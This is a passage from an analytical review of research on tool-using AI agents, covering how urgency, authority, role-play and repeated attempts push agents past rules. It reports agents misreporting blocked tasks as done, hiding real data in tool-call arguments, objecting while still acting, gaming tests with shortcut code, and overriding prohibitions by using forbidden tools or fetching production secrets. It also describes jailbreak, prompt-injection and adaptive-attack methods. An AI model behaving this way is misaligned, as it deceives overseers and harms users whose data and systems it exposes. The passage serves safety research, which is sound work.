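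Some of these cases are ambiguous because the agent may look up a record, notice that it is private and only then decline to pass it on. The benchmark scores this the same as refusing while carrying out the request. Cartagena and Teixeira respond that the query itself is the violation, because it reaches the data source whatever the agent writes later. That is clearly right for a deletion or a payment, but less convincing for a lookup whose result the agent doesn't share, and many of the benchmark's forbidden actions are lookups.

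However, a reply that contains no personal data does not prove that the model kept the data private. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced social security numbers and dates of birth with placeholders in its text but put the real values in the arguments of a tool call, so someone reading only the conversation would have seen the data redacted.

An agent can recognize that a prompt is manipulative and still act on it. In one run, the user assigned Claude a persona that ignores security rules. Claude identified this as manipulation and decided not to play the part, but it then requested four production secrets, including a database password. It reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, which would determine whether the user had permission. The harness blocked the calls, but nothing would have blocked them in an unmonitored run.

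A keyword classifier labeled 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as cases where the model acknowledged the risk and proceeded anyway. No one checked the classifier against human labels, so the proportion is only a rough guide. The pattern resembles the internal measurements of open models, which can still recognize harm after they stop refusing. It also shows a danger of thin guardrails, since the model relied on a second layer that its operator may never have built.

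### Enforcement reduced leaks but not attempts

Blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data under the neutral prompt, with reductions ranging from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM. The reductions were largest under the prompt that encouraged tool use, where the models leaked most. The models did not attempt forbidden calls detectably less often, so Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches these calls without deterring them, though their samples could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points.

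The design made deterrence very hard to detect, because the agent apparently had no sign that enforcement was on until the harness denied a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. An experimenter would have to count what agents attempt after a denial to find out whether they learn from it. Cartagena and Teixeira report only preliminary observations on this. Some models stopped after a denial, others retried through different tools, and a few reported success on tasks the harness had blocked.

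These rules still usefully reduced leaks, but they judged each call separately, so they would miss a harmful result that an agent assembles from several permitted calls.

### The same request with and without tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to isolate the effect of the tools themselves. They asked two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum into smaller payments. Each model received the same prompts and rules in three settings: without tools, with tools that blocked a forbidden transfer, and with tools that let it through.

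The prompts were ordinary requests rather than attacks, some with one added complication. When the models had tools, they broke or tried to break the rules in the following percentages of runs.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63 | 0 |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85 | 76 |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82 | 57 |
| Claimed administrative authority | 44 | 26 |
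| Emergency | 12 | 18 |

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but the results section lists violation rates for Mistral of 2% for claimed authority, 18% for arithmetic and 18% for emergencies. Mistral's rate for emergencies was also 18% with tools, so the tools didn't change the total for those requests.

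In one example, Llama and Mistral were both asked to move $2,000 as a correction. Without tools, the model replied that the sum exceeded the limit. With permissive tools, it made two transfers of $1,000, although the rules banned such splitting and nobody had suggested it. The emergency and authority framings produced fewer violations in Llama than the plain request did, so pressure cannot explain Llama's failures here.

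Yu and colleagues also found that, on the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs where the bank blocked such transfers and completed one in 41% of runs where the bank allowed them. They interpret the difference as harm that enforcement prevented. But the 41% comes from runs with no enforcement, so blocking cannot have caused the difference. The agents may have behaved differently in the two settings or attempted transfers that failed for other reasons.

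The comparison between text and tools has a similar weakness. The researchers counted bad advice when the model had no tools and forbidden transfers when it did. A model without tools cannot make a transfer, so some of the increase comes from the change in what they measured.

Rodríguez and colleagues note that this design also cannot separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being able to act through it. They added intermediate conditions to do so, using tasks from AgentHarm. Describing the model as an agent in the system prompt, without providing any tools, barely changed how often the eight open models they tested refused. Showing the models the tools but telling them to answer in prose lowered refusal in all eight. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of harmful requests in chat, 55.1% when it could see the tools but was told to answer in prose, and 9.6% when told to use them.

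The visible tools alone accounted for between 23% and 62% of each model's total drop in refusal. When the system prompt still contained a general instruction to call tools, the range was 35% to 88%. Some of the drop may again come from scoring, because the researchers used a judge model for the chat answers and a program that parsed tool calls for the rest. Scoring cannot explain the further drop when the models were told to act, since the same program scored both tool conditions.

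Gupta and colleagues started only from requests that a model had refused in chat, then gave the model a matched version of each request together with tools. Command R 7B made an unsafe call in 10% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 52%, although the two had refused at similar rates in chat (67% and 75%). A model's refusal rate in chat was therefore a poor guide to how often it would make unsafe calls. Model size didn't predict this well either, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama made an unsafe call in 23% of cases, more often than Command R 7B but less often than Qwen3-14B.

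Command R's low rate should be read with the same caution as Claude's in the GAP benchmark, because Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety instructions helped all five models but left Qwen at 39%, down from 63% with a neutral prompt.

The GAP benchmark's headline rates pool all seven kinds of request, so they do not separate out the effect of adding a persona or a claim to a plain request. Gupta and colleagues tested this more directly with a third version of each request, which added pressure or jailbreak-style framing. Unsafe calls on previously refused requests rose from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, stayed the same in Llama and Command R, and fell slightly in Gemma. Most of the gap between refusing in words and acting through tools was present without added pressure. However, the tool versions named particular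 tools and the chat versions did not, so the wording changed along with the setting.

In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) found that giving one 8-billion-parameter model access to tools raised the success rate of one kind of multi-turn attack and lowered it for two others.

### How much of the text training carries over

Cartagena and Teixeira state their main finding as a general rule, that text safety does not transfer to tool calls. Later evidence supports a weaker claim. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a tool that fetches a web page and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. The models fetched the page for 7.8% to 89.9% of these requests, compared with 95% to 100% when asked only to summarise the same page. The harmful purpose clearly made the models less likely to fetch the page,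 but it was far from reliable in stopping them.

A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the harmful calls. These calls only read a page, so most of the harm came from what the model wrote afterwards. Mistral-7B fetched the page least often of the seven models, but when it made no call, it often answered the harmful question from memory, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful. Counting calls alone would therefore have made it look like the safest model.

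Nawal and colleagues then trained models to refuse the same harmful requests in plain text and checked whether their tool calls changed. In three combinations of model and training method, harmful calls became less frequent but did not stop, and the model kept using the tool for harmless requests. Each combination was trained only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is evidence against the view that text training never affects tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest also training models on sequences of tool calls, using the benchmark's fixed rules to determine the reward, but they have not tested this.

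## Experiments on role-play, authority and urgency

To measure the effect of a framing, an experimenter has to keep the goal and the tools the same and change only the words around the request. For example, the office agent might delete a colleague's records in 5 of 100 runs after a plain request, and in 12 of 100 when the clerk adds that the matter is urgent. If nothing else changed, urgency accounts for the seven extra deletions, allowing for chance. But often something else does change, such as when an urgent message also tells the agent to skip a check, or a longer conversation gives it more chances to go wrong.

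### Urgency and authority with the task held fixed

*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) used a similar design in Korean, which marks politeness and social rank systematically. Kim, of the Korea AI Safety Institute, adapted 52 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark and paired each with a harmless task on the same topic. Every request had a neutral form, with nothing added, and five others that each began with a different fixed opening. The openings were polite, indirect or urgent, cited a superior's order, or offered to take responsibility for the outcome. Three native speakers checked that the adapted requests sounded natural and kept their purpose.

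Kim gave the requests to three open Qwen3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Without tools, none of them gave an unsafe answer to any form of any request. This measure is crude because the scoring program only checked for phrases of compliance or refusal, but the contrast with the tool runs is clear. With tools, a run counted as unsafe if the model's tool calls broke a safety rule of the simulated environment. The table gives the percentage of unsafe runs, with each figure based on 156 runs.

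| Form of the harmful request | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Polite | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Indirect | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Superior's order | 1.9 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Urgent | 5.8 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| Requester takes responsibility | 0.6 | 4.5 | 6.4 |

Urgency produced the most violations in all three models, with 9, 16 and 24 unsafe runs compared with 0, 3 and 8 for neutral wording. A superior's order had a much smaller effect, and none on the largest model. That model broke fewer rules when the request was polite or indirect than when it was neutral.

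Kim acknowledges a flaw in these figures. The model received each harmful request with a label identifying its form. In the urgent runs, it therefore had both the urgent sentence and a label marking the request as urgent, and the results cannot separate the effects of the two.

*Lumen-bench* tested similar framings on a much larger scale. It used 108 requests that sound like ordinary office work but are clearly wrong, such as removing women from a list of job candidates. Each request was run in five languages, under six pressure conditions and two system prompts, on 30 models, for 194,400 trials. Five of the six conditions added one sentence of pressure. The 21 tools had neutral names and legitimate uses, so a model could not refuse just because a tool sounded harmful.

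A judge model read each request, the reply and the tool calls, and decided whether the calls carried out a harmful action. One of the researchers labelled 83 cases, and the judge model agreed on 74 of them. The table gives the percentage of trials with a harmful action.

| Added sentence | Neutral system prompt | System prompt with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of prior approval | 15.10 | 3.79 |
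| Claim that this only extends something already agreed | 15.02 | 3.14 |
| Authority | 14.76 | 3.04 |
| Urgency | 14.03 | 2.49 |
| None | 12.27 | 2.35 |
| Claim that colleagues all do it | 10.68 | 1.74 |

The shifts are small. Under the neutral prompt, a claim of prior approval raised the rate by 2.8 percentage points compared with no pressure, and peer pressure lowered it by 1.6 points. The researchers suggest that models may recognise familiar manipulation, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

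A statistical analysis that allowed for differences between AI models, languages, prompts and types of request supports a real effect of authority. The estimated odds of a harmful action were about 1.4 times as high with an authority sentence as without one (95% confidence interval roughly 1.1 to 1.8). The odds are the number of harmful trials divided by the number of others. The analysis left out three AI models that never acted harmfully.

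### What the sentences contained besides pressure

Urgency ranked first in Kim's results but only fourth in *Lumen-bench*. The wording may partly explain the difference. Kim's urgent opening also included an instruction to leave procedural checks until later, and the opening that cited a superior included one to act without further confirmation. Native speakers rated how strongly each opening suggested skipping procedure, giving the urgent one 4.6 out of 5 and the superior's order 4.1. An agent that complied may have been following the instruction to skip the check, regardless of the urgency or the superior's rank.

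Kim therefore ran a second experiment of 1,872 runs, using versions that kept the urgency or the authority but told the agent to follow the necessary procedures, each paired with a neutral version of similar length. Urgency still produced more violations than the neutral version in every model: 7.7% against 2.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 5.1% against 1.9% for the 14-billion one and 8.3% against 6.4% for the largest. In the largest model, the gap shrank from 10.3 points in the first experiment to 1.9. Authority clearly raised violations in the middle model, barely raised them in the largest and lowered them in the smallest.

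None of the three urgency differences was statistically significant, and the arithmetic explains why. Kim compared tasks instead of single runs, because repeated runs of the same task tend to come out alike. In the smallest model, urgency led to more violations in three tasks, fewer in none, and the same number in the other 49. The test Kim used, a sign test, ignores the ties and asks how often chance alone would produce such a lopsided split if each remaining task could go either way. For three tasks out of three, the answer is

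2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

which is far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Six tasks out of six would give 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03, so with only three tasks that differed, no outcome could have passed. The middle model had the same split. In the largest, urgency did worse in six tasks and better in four, which is close to even.

The lack of a significant result for urgency is weak evidence against an effect, because violations were so rare that 52 tasks could have revealed only a large effect. Only authority in the middle model produced a significant difference, with violations in six tasks versus none. Kim made six comparisons without adjusting for that number, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

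The neutral counterpart for urgency asked the model to review the request calmly and check the procedures, which mildly encourages caution. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from the calm wording making the model safer. Kim also does not report whether the form label stayed in place for this second experiment.

A smaller check on 20 of the tasks was inconclusive. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, broke a rule in five of 40 urgent runs and two of 40 neutral ones. When Kim switched on reasoning in the smallest Qwen model, it broke a rule in none of 20 urgent runs and one of 20 neutral ones.

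*Lumen-bench* has similar overlaps. In its published example of an authority sentence, an executive urgently asks for the action, and its example of an urgency sentence adds that there is no time for the normal process. Each condition used four sentences per language, and the benchmark reports only their combined effect. The table shows how these particular sentences affected 30 models, but it would be a stretch to use it to rank authority against urgency in general.

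### The operator's instructions and the choice of model

*Lumen-bench* used two system prompts that described the same job and abilities. One also included a short passage instructing the model to evaluate each request carefully and refuse anything unethical, illegal or harmful. Models acted harmfully in 2.76% of trials with that passage and 13.64% without it. The difference of almost 11 percentage points is nearly four times the largest effect of any pressure sentence.

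A clear safety instruction therefore helps an operator more than one sentence of pressure helps a user, at least for requests like these, which were openly wrong and so easier for the instruction to prevent. With the instruction in place, a claimed approval still raised the rate from 2.35% to 3.79%. That is only 1.4 points, but it is a larger proportional increase than under the neutral prompt.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each made no tool calls in 6,480 trials, so no pressure sentence had any visible effect on them. Qwen3-14B acted harmfully in 46.0% of its trials. The average effects of authority and claimed approval thus come entirely from the other models, several of which complied with many requests no matter who made them. Each trial was a single request with no follow-up, so a rate of zero does not show how a model would respond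 to someone who keeps trying.

Language could also matter more than pressure. With the safety instructions, Llama-3.1-8B acted harmfully in 1.23% of English trials and 40.22% of Hindi ones. Across the 30 models, harmful actions under those instructions were reliably more common in Hindi and Portuguese than in English. The researchers wrote the requests in Portuguese and had Claude translate them into the other languages without systematic human review, so poor translations may explain part of the Hindi result. They also tested whether any kind of pressure worked better in another language than in English. None of the 40 comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

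### Whether the agents could do the work

An agent that cannot use its tools will look safe. To check for this, *Lumen-bench* paired 11 of the harmful requests with legitimate ones that needed the same kind of action, such as paying an authorised invoice instead of a bribe. Models completed 82.8% of the 3,300 legitimate trials. When a model had completed the legitimate task, it carried out the harmful counterpart 9.92% of the time, compared with 9.48% across all the pairs, so inability to use the tools lowered the average very little.

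The number of legitimate tasks completed matters more for individual models. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 legitimate tasks and none of the harmful ones, which is the result an operator wants. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed no harmful tasks, but this is less informative because it completed only 61 of the legitimate ones. Llama-3.1-8B completed only 22 legitimate tasks and still carried out 22 harmful ones.

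None of these control requests included a pressure sentence, so they cannot show whether pressure makes an agent more willing to do harm in particular or just more willing to act. Kim's benign requests help separate the two because they came in all six forms. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.5% of them with neutral wording, 64.1% with urgent wording and 94.2% when the requester offered to take responsibility. Under neutral wording the model had a perfect safety record, but it also completed few benign requests, so urgency may just have made it more willing to act.

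In the largest model, by contrast, urgency cut completion of benign tasks from 55.1% to 29.5% but tripled violations on harmful tasks, so a general readiness to act cannot explain the increase in violations. Kim mentions the form label only for harmful requests. If the benign requests had no such label, these changes are the study's clearest evidence that wording alone can change what an agent does with its tools.

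Different wordings also exposed violations in different tasks. In the second experiment, the largest model broke a rule in 12 of the 52 tasks when the request cited a superior, and in 21 under at least one of the four forms. Some of that increase came from having four times as many runs, since extra runs of a single form would also have exposed more tasks. But a developer who had tested the smallest model only with the original neutral wording would have found no violations.

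The 8.57% rate of say-do gaps in *Lumen-bench* is a rough estimate because it relies on the judge model's labels. The human reviewer agreed with 14 of the 21 cases the judge marked as say-do gaps. Adjusting for the judge's false positives and missed cases gives an estimate of 12.9%, with an interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. Some of these replies were warnings attached to a completed action rather than outright refusals.

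The researchers also replayed the stored calls in a mock company with invented employees and files. Of the calls that came with an objection, 69.3% changed something, nearly as high a share as the 74.2% of calls without one. Llama 4 Scout was the most inconsistent model, attaching an objection to half of its 272 substantive calls.

### Pressure from the work itself

Agents can also face pressure when no one is trying to manipulate them. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) put 12 models into simulated jobs in four high-risk areas, including cybersecurity and chemical security. Each agent had two imitation tools, either of which would complete its task, according to its instructions. The instructions also forbade one of the tools and explained the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, so the agent could keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden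 tool.

If the agent had not used the forbidden tool by the end of the first round, it received up to 12 more messages, each adding pressure of one type. The types included deadlines, financial losses, shrinking resources and threats to replace the agent. The senders became more senior as the messages went on. The agent had up to 12 turns to respond to each message.

Agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end, averaged over the models. The rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3, from 3.6% to 12.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 37.1% to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly, the models answered more than 99% of the time that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool, so the violations did not come from confusion about the rule.

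How much of this increase comes from pressure is hard to say. The baseline covers one round, while the full test covers up to 13 and counts a single misuse anywhere in them. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of scenarios at baseline. If it had run that same risk in every round, with no effect of pressure at all, the total after 13 rounds would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ ≈ 0.47

or 47%. The measured figure was 46.1%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation turns a baseline of 3.7% into 39%, but the model reached 77.8%, so something beyond the number of rounds was at work. It could have been the pressure, the growing pile of errors from the permitted tool, or both.

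Sehwag and colleagues report that many agents switched to the forbidden tool immediately after a new message. More than 90% of GPT-4o's misuses happened this way. This suggests that the messages had an effect, but each message also reopened a task that the agent may have just abandoned. Repeating the test with neutral reminders in place of the pressure messages would show how much the pressure adds.

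One comparison in the study avoids this problem. The researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept its function, the warning and the pressure the same. Average misuse at the end of the test rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and for OpenAI's o4-mini it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Both versions had the same number of rounds, so the difference comes from the wording, though of the tool's name rather than the request. An agent's apparent caution may therefore depend on how a developer named its tools.

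### Permission seems to matter more than stress

Several of these results suggest that models respond more to being told an action is acceptable than to an emotional tone. In *Lumen-bench*, a claim of prior approval had the largest effect of the five sentences. Much of the urgency effect Kim found in the largest model disappeared when the permission to postpone checks was removed.

*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) found the same in text, without tools. The main experiment gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four programming problems that have no honest solution, such as adding up a list of any length in a fixed time. After the model's first attempt, a follow-up message in one of eight tones asked it to continue. Usman then checked whether the final answer admitted that the problem was impossible or used wording associated with a shortcut.

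The message Usman called "pressure" led to shortcut language in 11 of 20 conversations. The urgent message did so in three, the threat to cancel the project in two, and the calm message in none. But the "pressure" message also said explicitly that a shortcut was acceptable, while the urgent and threatening messages did not. Usman concludes that explicit permission is a stronger trigger than stress in general.

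The scoring method weakens that conclusion somewhat. A program searched the answers for certain phrases, some of which appeared in the "pressure" message itself, so it would have counted a model that just repeated the message as taking a shortcut. A more reliable sign of a shortcut is code that passes all the tests the model could see but fails some hidden ones. That happened in three of the 20 "pressure" conversations and one of the 20 in which the message mentioned a watching audience. The calm message was also far from neutral, since it asked for the most truthful answer. In a separate comparison, a model with 2 billion parameters admitted that the problem was impossible 15 of 20 times after the calm message and 2 of 20 times after the "pressure" message.

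Usman also measured how far each tone moved the small model's activations away from their values in the calm condition. Urgency moved them the most and "pressure" the least, although their effects on behaviour would suggest the reverse. A monitor based only on the size of this change would therefore have wrongly ranked the urgent message as the most concerning.

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) at IBM had simulated customers try to get tool-using airline agents to break company rules. Customers who tailored their persuasion to the company's policy obtained forbidden actions considerably more often than those who used emotional appeals, insistence or a generic jailbreak. The emotional and insistent customers did only slightly better than an ordinary customer with no strategy. This comparison used 20 tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent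 and the customer. The policy-aware customers also had a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, to analyse the policy and plan what to say, so knowledge of the rules was not their only advantage.

Nakash and colleagues conclude that tests based on generic pressure underestimate the risk from a dishonest customer. A claim that bears on a rule gives the agent an apparent reason to think the action is allowed, which an appeal to sympathy does not. The harness can often check such claims against the company's own records before it runs a tool call.

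The result for Kim's offer to take responsibility does not fit this pattern. The offer also sounds like permission, and native speakers rated it 3.9 out of 5 as a sign of authorisation, but it led to fewer violations than urgency in every model.

### Role-play and the 90% figure

*Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (2025) reports that prompts built on fictional characters or hypothetical scenarios had a success rate of 89.6%, where success meant that a model produced content it should have refused. This is probably the source of the claim, often repeated in articles about AI security, that role-play attacks succeed in nearly 90% of attempts. The figure covers only text output, so it can't be used to estimate how often role-play would get an agent to delete a record.

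Even for text, *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* does not isolate the effect of role-play, because its success rate for role-play prompts does not show how many of the same requests would have worked without the fiction. Other kinds of prompt also had high success rates, with 81.4% for logical traps and moral dilemmas and 76.2% for encoded text. The models that complied included Vicuna and Mistral, open models that are now long out of date. Results also varied by subject, and prompts that sought malicious code through disguised wording or a claimed educational purpose succeeded 58.3% of the time.

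Chowdhury and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared the same harmful requests with and without a role-play wrapper. It is therefore well established that role-play has a large effect on the text that small open models produce, even without the 90% figure.

Roles can also come from developers, who assign characters to chatbots for teaching and entertainment. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to such characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They had seven models play eight fictional figures, including a vampire and a conceited hunter. At ten points in each conversation, they tested the models with 450 questions, some harmful and some that only looked harmful. They measured only text answers.

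At the start of the conversation, models with a persona answered more of the harmful questions than the same models without one. They also refused more of the harmless questions, so the persona had made them worse at telling the two apart. As the conversation went on, they refused harmful questions more often and behaved more like the models without a persona. They also stayed in character less, and this happened faster when users asked for practical help than when they interviewed the character. Larger models stayed in character better, but they also did so less over time.

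A safety test with one question and one answer would therefore measure a persona when it is most harmful. A working agent's conversations are closer to the practical kind, so an assigned role might fade there too, but confirming this would require a test with tools. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also chose familiar characters from an existing collection, none designed to get around refusals, so the fading they found may not apply to a role that an attacker has written for that purpose.

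There is little evidence on role-play against agents that use tools. Neither Kim nor *Lumen-bench* included it, and the main results of the GAP benchmark and of Gupta and colleagues do not separate it from other framings. AgentHarm's chatbot jailbreak template also worked on agents, but it is unknown how much of that effect a fictional role could produce alone.

### Which effects hold for tool calls

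It is well established that wording can change an agent's tool calls while the task stays the same. Kim's benign requests and the renamed tools in *PropensityBench* both produced large differences. *Lumen-bench* provides evidence that authority, or a claimed approval, has a specific effect, but the effect was small on average and absent in the three models that never called a tool.

Pressure can also affect models in opposite directions, which the average does not show. In Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, claimed authority and emergencies made Llama break the transfer rules less often than a plain request did, but made Mistral break them more often. An operator cannot know whether pressure makes a particular agent less safe, or by how much, without testing that agent.

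The evidence that urgency has an effect is weaker than Kim's headline figures suggest. Results were worse for urgent requests than for neutral ones in all three Qwen models and in *Lumen-bench*, so urgency probably has some effect. But the largest differences came from wording that also told the agent to put off its checks, and the controlled differences were too small to confirm with 52 tasks. *PropensityBench* tested pressure that builds up during work. It leaves little doubt that agents with a failing tool and insistent managers often turn to a forbidden tool, but it does not show how often they would do so without the managers.

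The strongest evidence for the effects of role-play comes from models' text responses. Measurements of models' internal activity give a reason to expect that role-play would affect tool calls too. The effects of emotional tone in Usman's study and of assigned characters in long conversations were also shown only in text, and Usman's study used only two very small models.

A direct test of role-play would give agents the same harmful task and tools, with and without a role-play framing, and count their tool calls. It would need to include the strongest current models. The most capable models in *Lumen-bench* ignored all the one-sentence framings, so one attempt per request may reveal nothing about them.

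## Repeated attempts and public competitions

In most of the experiments described so far, an agent received each harmful request only once or a few times. An attacker can keep trying, so a guardrail that stops 98% of attempts may still fail within hours.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances of the next. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

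1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 2%, the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 18% over 10 attempts and 87% over 100, passing one half at the 35th attempt. A guardrail twenty times as good, with p = 0.1%, would hold the chance to about 10% over 100 attempts, but it would reach 63% over 1,000.

Adding a second layer can help more. Suppose the harness also checks each call and misses 2% of the forbidden ones, independently of the model's mistakes. Both layers then fail in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts drops to about 4%. But the same false claim may get past both the model and the check. If the check misses half of the forbidden calls that the model makes, the joint failure rate is 1%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

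Added safeguards also help less when an attacker can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic showing that extra safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, working as a coding agent, from 7.03% to 2.09%, a drop of about 70%. For the older Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat reported that safeguards cut the success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a drop of about a quarter. The models and settings differ, so repetition is not the only possible reason for the smaller benefit, but we would expect a smaller benefit from the arithmetic of repeated attempts.

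### When some tasks never fail

An average failure rate of 2% can describe an agent that fails 2% of the time on every forbidden task, or one that fails 10% of the time on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest. The table shows the average share of tasks that an attacker would break.

| Attempts per task | Every task fails 2% of the time | A fifth of tasks fail 10% of the time, the rest never |
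|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 100 | 87% | 20% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 20% |

A test with one attempt per task could not distinguish these agents. The uneven agent is safer against an attacker who needs one particular action, unless that action is among the weak fifth. But an attacker who would accept any harmful action will find one of its weak tasks very quickly.

Real models also tend to resist some harmful prompts better than others. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attacks on chat models with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over all prompts shrank much more slowly, because a small share of prompts had extremely low success rates. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers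 broke it on every prompt within their budget, so no group of resistant prompts slowed the average.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this unevenness into a forecasting method. They describe the spread of success rates across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the average success rate is then approximately

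1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant and α depends on how many requests have success rates close to zero. The more such requests there are, the smaller α is and the more slowly the average rises. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. A ranking from single attempts can therefore be wrong for a patient attacker.

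Both studies measured text answers, but the success rate of planted-text attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 rose similarly with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rate is close to this at 10 attempts but much lower at 100 because some cases are more resistant than others.

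The share of cases still unbroken fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100, a little over half its earlier value. If the pattern in Feng and colleagues' formula held, another tenfold increase in attempts would cut the share by the same proportion, to about 21%, so attacks would succeed within 1,000 attempts in roughly 79% of cases. This extrapolates from two points, but it illustrates how much risk can remain beyond the number of attempts a developer tests.

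### Known attacks and new ones

The formula assumes that p stays fixed, but a real attacker can use each refusal to find a better attack, which raises p.

In January 2025, CAISI published tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted hijacking. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich in which an agent works on a legitimate task and encounters planted text meant to redirect it. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time.

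CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the user tasks in one simulated office, and tested them on other tasks there. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which simulated travel booking, a bank and the messaging service Slack, although nobody had designed them for those settings. The model is long out of date, but the comparison still matters because a developer who had tested only the known attacks would have estimated the risk at about a seventh of what a few skilled people could achieve.

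CAISI's success rate rose from 57% to 80% when it made 25 attempts, so some attacks must have been far harder than others. If the attacker had achieved each of the five goals 57% of the time in every setting, nearly every attack would have worked at least once in 25 attempts. The goals also differed in potential harm, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results for each goal separately, because an attack that rarely succeeds may do the most damage.

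Adaptive attacks also work better than fixed ones against more recent models, at least in tests of text answers. The Italian institute AI4I (2026) made roughly 50,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with fixed templates, including role-play and encoded text, and confirmed harmful answers in at most 0.2% of them. Nearly all the confirmed failures came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal. It usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little. Ready-made role-play prompts seem nearly useless against these two models, but a program can adapt prompts to the models cheaply and without an expert.

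### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition

Public competitions bring many more attackers and more varied attacks. The largest of 2025 ran from 8 March to 6 April on Gray Swan's website, with the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. The models played agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, such as a medical clerk who must not open other patients' records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, but they saw its responses immediately.

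Participants broke every model on every forbidden behaviour. In selected results from Gray Swan (2025), the success rate per attempt still differed more than fourfold between models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% |
| Grok 2 | 3,470 | 83,715 | 4.15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% |

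That is about one success in 68 attempts for the strongest model and about one in 15 for the weakest. Choosing the stronger model would have given a company a real advantage, but against a persistent attacker it would mostly have delayed a successful attack.

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, later selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With one attack per behaviour, the models violated 20% to 60% of the policies. With 10 attacks, most models violated nearly all of them, and with 100, almost all did. These figures describe an attacker who already has a collection of attacks that worked on some model, although they are often quoted as the time it takes to break an agent. The rates in the table suggest that someone starting without such a collection would need more attempts.

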